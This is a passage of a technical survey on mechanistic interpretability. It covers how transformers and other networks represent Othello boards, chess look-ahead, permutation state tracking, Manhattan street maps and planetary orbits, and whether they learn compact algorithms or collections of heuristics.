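Researchers can plot features against a known quantity, such as the orientation of a curve or the length of a line, but for most features nobody knows in advance which quantity to measure. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) introduced a test that uses sparse autoencoders to find features that need several dimensions and do not break down into simpler ones. The test found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months, although Feucht and colleagues could not find the month circle at the layer where Llama 3.1 8B does the addition.

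Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. None represented a curve with a small group of dictionary entries that together span its space and all fire along its whole length, though this is possible in principle. Rebuilding a curve took many more entries than the curve has dimensions, and the entries overlapped irregularly. For the curve of calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some entries that fire every ten years and others that carry information about the decade. These resemble the modulo and range heuristics in Llama's arithmetic neurons, and here both kinds of entry come from a single quantity.

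Entries for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions, so grouping them by direction may split up a family. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries fire together, using a model from statistical physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if entry i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two entries after accounting for the other entries. It is positive for entries that fire together and strongly negative for entries that rarely do, such as those that cover separate stretches of a curve. Either kind of coupling can indicate that two entries belong to the same family. In a small test with three entries each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings separated the three families, but the similarity of the entries' directions did not.

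Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a previously undescribed group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable because many entries respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups. The couplings also don't show whether the model uses a group as a unit. Nor do they supply a number from which to calculate when each entry fires, so an explanation of the group still has to list its members one by one.

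## Board-game transformers: local rules, board representations and look-ahead

Board games make it easier to look for a common pattern behind many narrow rules, because researchers already know the short rule that a network would have to learn. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 8 by 8 squares, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A move on an empty square s is therefore legal if, for some direction d (along a row, column or diagonal) and some number n of at least 1,

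s + d, s + 2d, …, s + nd hold opposing discs, and s + (n + 1)d holds one of the player's own

This condition is the same for every square. A network that learns the game from examples could learn this one condition or separate rules for separate parts of the board.

### A network trained on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The training data were only lists of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. On unseen games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues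 trained the network without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves.

Probes trained to predict whether each square was black, white or empty tested whether the network tracks the board. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with an extra non-linear layer reduced the error to 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network.

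They then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted its activity until the probe decoded a board with one disc's colour changed, and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per board, versus 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent:

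| Method of predicting a square | Best accuracy at any layer |
|--|--|
| Most common colour for that square and move number | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. A linear probe can't compute this either-or combination from separate representations of whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

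The linear code let Nanda and colleagues edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 mistakes per board, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

The list of moves in an Othello game shows which squares are occupied and who first played on each, so a probe might score well without any information about flipped discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with simple baselines that ignore flips, the fullest of which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. It concludes that the evidence for a board representation is strongest with the relative labels. It also reports that the network's top move is legal in 99.94 percent of positions, but in only 98.67 percent of those that follow a pass. A player with no legal move has to pass, which breaks the alternation of turns, and the input doesn't mark passes.

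The board representation may have a short description. Separate probes for 64 squares and three states use 192 directions, but a network could build the direction for "C4 is mine" from one vector for C4 and another for "mine". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports shared structure of this general kind, with squares and colours as distinct concepts.

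Other networks show the same result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on 2,000 random games, 34 to 77 percent of the models' top moves were illegal. After training on the full set of 20 million, the figure was below 0.1 percent for every model. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game.

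Yuan and Søgaard compared models without probes by looking for a linear map W that turns one model's activity F₁ into another's, F₂, minimising ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. They found very similar board features across the models and matched them with up to 99 percent accuracy without giving the method any paired examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board representation than earlier work. The result shows that different models learn similar features, but they could share features that none of them uses to choose a move. The edits in Othello-GPT are better evidence that a model uses its board features.

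### A rule about A4 that sometimes misfires

An accurate board representation could come from a compact algorithm or from many local rules. In the summer of 2024, a team in a training programme run by Nanda tried to work out how Othello-GPT computes the board and derives the legal moves from it. Their best guess was that the network has learned a bag of independent heuristics.

The main example is a neuron in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4, the next three squares in line, as "yours". "Yours" refers to the opponent of the player about to move, here the player who took A4. The rule is often right because a disc on A4 can trap discs along this line. It can be wrong because the neuron does not check the discs' colours, and the move may have trapped discs in another direction instead.

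The team's working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, tracks the neuron across 50 games. In 13 of them, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "yours" after the move on A4. The neuron did not fire in the six games where one of the two squares was empty, but it fired wrongly in the seven where one or both were "mine". Later layers corrected the mistake, and in six of these seven games the probe did not show the right owner until layer 3 or 4.

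The team also explained part of the rule's mechanism. When B4 is still empty, a neuron in layer 0 fires and suppresses the A4 neuron. Three attention heads carry information to the layer 0 neuron about whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. The team did not look for the corresponding check on C4.

The A4 rule is a small part of how the network determines who owns these squares. In the game where the team found the rule, the neuron contributed about 37 percent of the change that marked C4 as "yours", and the move on A4 accounted for about 60 percent of the neuron's activation. The rule therefore explains a little over a fifth of that change. Two other neurons that push squares in the same line towards "yours" contributed about another 30 percent. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

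One neuron is not enough evidence that the whole board comes from such rules. The team's more general evidence is that the representation of a square often strengthens and weakens several times between layers 0 and 4. We would expect this if many unreliable rules were adding to the representation and correcting one another, but other procedures that refine an estimate in stages could produce it too.

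### Neurons for legal moves

The evidence for local rules is broader in the step from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, one for each possible combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs. The team looked for neurons that fire when any of several patterns for the same move is present, and scored them by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the neuron's firings that occur when one of its patterns is present, and R is the share of positions with such a pattern that make the neuron fire. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that meet this threshold cover 75.2 percent of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises coverage to 90.6 percent, leaving about 100 patterns uncovered.

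When the team ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the associated move fell by 1.5 percent on average, while the probabilities of other moves rose by 0.03 percent. The effect was small but specific to the associated move. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by 15 percent on average, so these neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. The team suspects they help even out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

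Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. These "clock neurons" could support another heuristic, since corners and edges are rarely or never legal early in the game and more often legal later. The team did not establish how the network uses these neurons, and could not rule out that it has learned a single succinct algorithm in addition to its local rules.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network uses more than one method. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of those may be legal, so simpler rules could be enough. The board representation still matters, because edits to it still change the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.112 mistakes per board.

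### Testing the rules on a larger scale

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from up to four successive yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is "yours". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The rest may follow longer rules or take part in computations spread over many neurons.

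They then replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead fixed the same neurons at their average activation, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. Researchers used the same kind of replacement test on the small modular-addition networks.

Another experiment tested whether neurons support a move for the reason given by their trees. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons linked to one pattern and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 block, the results were as follows:

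| Effect on the legal move | Pattern linked to the neurons | Other pattern |
|--|--|--|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons therefore do much of what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so something else in the network also supports that move. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified all the mechanisms involved.

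*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) reports a less favourable result for the step that updates the board. Maar looked for neurons that detect when a line of "mine" discs has to change colour because it ends at a "yours" disc. For each move, he kept only the neurons matching the rules that applied and replaced all others with their average activation. This predicted the colour changes no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were still active.

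Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. He also warns that he tested only a narrow set of rules and may have made a programming error. His set leaves out the A4 rule, for example, because that rule checks whether squares are occupied and ignores disc colour. Keeping only exact rules may also remove many approximate rules that the network depends on. The evidence for single-neuron rules is much stronger for legal moves than for updating the board.

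### Why the network can't replay the game

The obvious way to track an Othello board is to apply each move to the board left by the move before it:

Bₜ = U(Bₜ₋₁, mₜ)

where mₜ is the move at time t, Bₜ is the resulting board and U places the new disc and turns over the trapped ones. In the online discussion of the 2024 results, a commenter pointed out that a transformer can't follow this procedure through a long game.

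When a layer processes the current move, it can read the output of earlier layers at previous moves, but not that of its own layer or later ones. If the board after move 10 is complete at layer 5, a computation that needs it can start only in layer 6 at move 11, and the next only in layer 7 at move 12, after which the network has no layers left. As Nanda and colleagues note, a 60-move game would need 60 layers, while Othello-GPT has eight.

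The network therefore has to compute the current board from earlier boards that are only partly computed. The commenter suggested that in Othello-GPT "partly computed" means probably right according to heuristics. The network could instead, for example, complete the upper half of the board before the lower half, but this would waste capacity whenever most of the discs are in one half. Another participant thought that the network might already perform nearly as well as its architecture allows.

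Maar found a mechanism that fits this argument. Most attention heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's. They appear to copy the colour of each disc from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18, but the heads carried over the right one from move 16, when the disc had last changed colour. Maar calls this description a rough approximation, but it predicted the colours written by the attention layers with 82 percent accuracy overall and up to 97 percent for some layers, moves and squares.

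He also found that the board at each layer is very accurate up to a certain point in the game and then gets worse, as one would expect if longer games need more steps of computation. However, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) used a linear probe to recover the board to some extent even from a one-layer Othello-GPT. That network has no access to a computed earlier board, so it must estimate the current one directly from the moves.

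A transformer checks all squares in one pass, so even a general rule for legal moves would need a copy for each square, much as a circuit that adds numbers in parallel needs many small logic operations. Finding separate neurons for separate squares therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a general rule. But the recurrence argument excludes only one compact algorithm, replaying the game move by move. Nobody in the discussion proved that no shorter parallel procedure exists, or that Othello-GPT's rules are close to optimal.

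### Look-ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT was trained on games of random legal moves, so its training did not reward planning. Whether a network looks ahead is a separate question from whether it represents the board or how it computes that representation. Researchers can study look-ahead separately in chess networks that receive the board as input.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The program normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but they studied the network without the search. In a single pass through its 15 layers, it assigns a probability to each legal move, and it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could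 examine its activity square by square.

They started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have one winning move. They kept 22,500 that the network solves and a weaker version does not, because simple heuristics are less likely to solve these. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as a move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

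To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the strong network's choice but barely affected the weaker one. They then patched activity from the changed position into the original, one square at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the first move's end square and the square they had changed, patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

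One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the end square of the third move to the end square of the first. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 that attend to squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the end square of the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could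 do after a future move. Each head is, on its own, a local rule about how one piece moves, so local rules can also be parts of a look-ahead mechanism.

A probe also identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network. However, the probe needs the first move as input, and the researchers tested it only on puzzles the network solves.

These experiments leave several explanations open. A network that recognises a familiar sacrifice followed by checkmate would also need information about h4, even if it did not work through the moves in order. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for puzzles without this feature. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks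 ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances. He also found evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves, which makes it more like search. However, its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

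A network may also not play the move its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to determine whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead, so preferences learned from other positions can outweigh the result of a useful algorithm.

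### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation of future actions that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps in advance. Their experiments showed that this plan affects the network's behaviour. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

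Unlike a transformer processing a list of moves, a recurrent network passes its internal state from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a plan it has already started. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moves in circles, which gives it more steps to compute before it has to commit to a push. Taufeeque and colleagues show that training rewards this behaviour. They also extended the network to puzzles much larger than those it was trained on, which suggests that its planning method does not depend on the original board size.

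## Tracking a changing state: shortcuts, scans and inconsistent maps

Following an Othello board is an example of state tracking, in which a model reads a series of changes and works out the situation they lead to. The shell game is a simpler example. Three cups hold the objects A, B and C, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. Each swap is a permutation, which we can write by listing the new positions of the objects in positions 1, 2 and 3. Swapping positions 1 and 2 is 213, because the first object moves to position 2, the second moves to position 1 and the third stays where it is. Here are four swaps:

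| Positions swapped | Permutation | Order afterwards | Product so far |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 and 2 | 213 | B A C | 213 |
| 2 and 3 | 132 | B C A | 312 |
| 1 and 2 | 213 | C B A | 321 |
| 2 and 3 | 132 | C A B | 231 |

The state is the product of all the permutations so far. After two swaps it is 312, meaning A is now in position 3, B in position 1 and C in position 2. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order would give 231, so a model that only counts how often each swap occurs can't work out the final order.

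### Shallow solutions for long sequences

A transformer that updated the state once per layer would need 100 layers to track 100 swaps, just as it would need one layer per move to replay an Othello game. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that much shallower solutions exist for every finite automaton, a system with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. A huge lookup table would also meet this definition, so they concentrated on shortcuts that don't need an enormous number of neurons.

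One shortcut combines the changes with each other instead of updating the state after each one. In the table, the first two swaps combine to 312, and so do the last two. Applying 312 twice gives 231, the correct final state. A network can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes only seven rounds for 100 swaps.

For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. A network can work out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch by using one attention layer to add up the flips and an MLP to determine whether the total is odd. It can also track the order of three cups, because every order is one of three rotations, either mirrored or not. The network counts the mirrorings, uses that count to decide whether each rotation goes forwards or backwards, and adds up the rotations modulo 3. Liu and colleagues proved that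 counters and simple memory units are enough for a large class of automata, called solvable automata.

The group of rearrangements of five cups is not solvable. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, moderate width and limited numerical precision can't track the cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that count their inputs. In NC¹, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Computer scientists expect the classes to differ but have not proved it. The limit applies to unbounded lengths, so a transformer may still have enough layers for 100 swaps.

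Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 100 inputs from 19 automata, including the five-cups task. For every automaton with finitely many states, the best of 20 training runs was over 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Accuracy fell when the sequences were longer or contained unusual numbers of flips. In training, each input in the light-switch task had a 50 percent chance of being a flip, so totals above about 65 were rare. The researchers suggest that the MLP memorises whether each total is odd or even and fails on totals it has seldom seen. If so, the network has a general method for counting flips but not for working out the parity of the count. An LSTM, which updates its state step by step, had no such trouble with longer or unusual sequences.

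### An associative scan and a parity heuristic

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated which method transformers learn to use. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects, and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the state after every step. Most of their detailed analysis is of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model.

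Some of the models showed signs of an associative scan, which combines neighbouring steps in a tree. If h(t, l) is the product that layer l holds at position t, the rule is

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

Each layer joins two neighbouring blocks, so layer 1 holds products of two permutations, layer 2 products of four and layer 3 products of eight. This algorithm is compact because one rule covers every position and layer and gives the right state for any sequence the layers can span.

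Other models combined a scan with parity, meaning whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. After four swaps the parity is even, so the state must be 123, 231 or 312. With five objects, parity excludes 60 of the 120 states. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the swaps, so these models can compute it in their early layers and use a scan for the rest. It acts as a heuristic here because it narrows the options to half of the states without identifying the correct one.

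To distinguish the two mechanisms, the researchers changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changes the final state. They then patched in activity from the original sequence at one layer, for all positions up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer returned. In a scan, the effect of the first permutation spreads over twice as many positions with each layer, so the stretch they need to restore also doubles. Both kinds of model showed this pattern. In the parity models, restoring certain stretches recovered part of the answer but left it with the wrong parity, because the final position had already received the parity information in an earlier layer.

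Probes gave matching results. In the parity models, a linear probe could read parity from early layers, well before it could read the full state. In the other models, it could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. The parity models also had attention heads that focused on odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest of these heads focused on them at 90.1 percent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3 percent for the highest-scoring head in a model without the heuristic.

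Li and colleagues caution that a model using either mechanism must show these patterns, but other mechanisms could produce them too. They did not work out how the parity models compute the rest of the state, and suspect that this step may depend on memorisation. Those models tracked parity correctly on longer sequences than they tracked the full state. Models without the heuristic began to fail on both at the same length, and generally did better on long sequences. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) also casts doubt on whether transformers learn a fully general scan, because its results on five objects suggest that they learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length.

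Which mechanism a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting parameters, and very little on its size. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the scan without parity, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the parity version. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, and sometimes the order of the training data was enough to change the outcome. The researchers could also steer a model to the parity version by first training it to predict parity, or to the scan without parity by first training it on artificial documents with recurring topics.

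A model can also learn the heuristic without the rest of the algorithm. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch and found that many track only a class of possible states. The even permutations of four objects fall into three classes of four. After the first 16 steps of a sequence, one transformer identified the right class 99.96 percent of the time but the exact state only 24.98 percent of the time, as expected if it guesses evenly among the four. The full set of permutations of four objects splits by parity into two classes of 12, so a model that tracks only parity should identify the exact state in one in 12, or 8.33 percent, of the cases where it has the right parity. After five million training updates, a transformer on that task tracked the exact state for only nine steps. Beyond that, it identified the exact state in 8.28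 percent of the cases where it had the right parity.

Reordering the earlier inputs barely changed most of these transformers' predictions at later steps. Zhang and Li proved that a model that ignores order can always identify these classes but can't reliably narrow the state any further. Recurrent networks stopped at these classes less often. One LSTM tracking five objects narrowed the 120 possible states to classes of 24, then 6, then 2, and finally to the exact state.

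During training, most of these experiments showed the model the correct state after every step, which ordinary text rarely does. When Liu and colleagues revealed fewer of the states for five objects, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while an LSTM still found one. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) likewise reports that transformers need frequent information about the state to follow variables that a Python program shuffles. Recent language models vary widely on long inputs. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents with 1,000 room swaps each. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one.

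### Taxi routes and the map they imply

A driver following directions also has a state, made up of the current intersection and the destination. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to test whether a transformer can learn the street map of Manhattan from lists of turns. The test is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the 1950s. Histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, while different states must differ in at least one continuation, which may be long.

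Checking only the next step can miss such differences. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of states, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal on one but not the other.

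The Manhattan map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as north or southwest. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on shortest paths, on shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks. The largest training set had 91 million random walks and the largest models had 1.5 billion parameters.

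The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sampled routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 percent. The distinction test looks at the continuations that separate two different states. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really do separate the states, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model identifies.

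| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The values for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 66 percent of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10 percent, only 6 percent were valid. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 74 percent of its routes valid even when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with random legal ones.

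Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much more accurate, so the model's errors were not just random.

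The training task partly explains the low distinction scores. A model trained only on shortest paths should give legal detours almost no probability, and it can choose the best turn without a full map. But the training task doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the best route to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached its current intersection.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internals and concluded that it has an accurate map but sometimes tracks its position on the map incorrectly. At one layer, they could decode 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn led to the destination in at least one test case for 99.3 percent of testable intersections. Streets were harder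 to recover. After they inserted an intersection and a turn, the correct next intersection had the largest rise in activity for 76.6 percent of streets.

The model continually estimates its position from several recent steps. The directions that represent the intersections are all crowded into a small part of the residual stream, so noise can make the wrong one most active when the signal for the true position is weak. This happens mostly when the destination is still far away after many moves, which is very rare in training. Beckmann and colleagues sorted over 93 percent of illegal moves into four types of failure. Removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type.

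The map also helps explain why the model's next turn is nearly always legal. The intersections have only 104 different sets of legal turns, and the model uses similar directions in the residual stream for intersections with the same set. The intersections it confuses often allow the same turns, so it can correct its position before the mistake leads to an illegal turn.

Beckmann and colleagues also challenge the compression test. For all 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, they could decode the correct intersection after both routes, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 while the decoded position stayed correct. A low score can therefore come from difficult continuations as well as from a failure to recognise that two routes end in the same place. But their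 detailed analysis covers the random-walk model, which already had the best scores, and the shortest-path models may have less accurate maps.

Even a perfect map of Manhattan would have a long description, because it would have to list the irregular streets. Only the procedure that updates the position and looks up the legal turns would be compact. Training can make the map more consistent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that compression improves when transformers learn to predict several turns at once.

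### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A model may track a state well enough for its original task and still not use it when it learns something new. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed an "inductive bias probe" in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train many copies of a model further, each on a different small artificial dataset whose answers depend only on the state, and see how each copy extrapolates to other inputs. If the model uses the state, each copy should give the same answer to inputs with the same state, and often different answers to inputs with different states.

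A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star, predicted the next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But after further training to predict simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. Each sample produced a different formula, and none resembled the real law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and independent of distance. Symbolic regression found the correct law every time from the predictions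 of a comparison model that received the true state. The result shows that the transformer's predictions follow no common law. It doesn't show that the transformer contains five separate laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula even for poor predictions.

Vafa and colleagues found that models tend to treat Othello boards alike if the boards allow the same legal moves. When they trained a model to output the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board still had the right legal moves. This is compatible with probes accurately recovering the board from Othello-GPT, because a model can represent the whole board without relying on all of it when it learns a new task.

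Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure on orbits to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. The trained model had learned only a rough number line for them (R² of about 0.86), which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. In a simpler task with V bins and D training tokens, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that

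1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

An equally good number line with ten times as many bins therefore needs about 14 times as much data. More data helped less and less at large scales, and longer embedding vectors hardly helped beyond a certain point, so a larger model and more text would not easily have solved the problem.

The researchers then gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples to stop errors from building up. With a long history of positions, the models fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued along it, consistent with Kepler's laws. When the researchers restricted attention to the most recent positions, the models developed representations of Newtonian forces instead.

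A model can predict these orbits without computing gravity. The simulations left out the pull between planets, so each planet follows an ellipse around its star. A model that fits ellipses would have a compact algorithm for the task, but it could still fail a test based on forces. However, the evidence of ellipse-fitting comes from the new transformers, and the original one may have used a less regular method. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says his team asked only whether models have so far moved from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

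## What errors reveal about the computation behind an answer

Anyone who can use a model can collect its mistakes, without the access to weights that studying its internals requires. A compact algorithm and a heuristic ensemble should produce different mistakes, so researchers often use error patterns to infer which one a model relies on. This inference can be wrong, because a correct algorithm also produces regular errors if something disturbs its intermediate values.

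Errors can cluster near the point where the answer changes even when the procedure contains no heuristic. For example, weighing two bags on a kitchen scale and comparing the readings is a correct way to find the heavier one. If each reading can be off by about 10 grams, the comparison will often be wrong for bags of 500 and 505 grams but not for bags of 500 and 900 grams.

Errors also build up over many steps. If each step works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, a procedure with ten steps gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and one with 100 steps only 37 percent. Falling accuracy on longer problems is therefore compatible with either mechanism. In other respects their predictions differ:

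| Behaviour | Sound procedure with noise | Heuristic ensemble |
|--|--|--|
| Where errors fall | Near points where the answer changes | Where rules conflict or too few apply |
| Same problem in other words | No change once the model has read the problem correctly | Can change which rules apply |
| Unfamiliar task with equally many steps | Little change | Worse if the rules fit only the familiar task |
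| Conflicting cues | Errors in both directions | Errors mostly in favour of the stronger cue |

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

When a question asks which of two measurements is larger, the numbers and the units can suggest different answers. For example, 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm, although 1.2 is the smaller number. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, put such questions to seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name the larger quantity without first reasoning in text. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to 10,000, and the units were metric, imperial or both.

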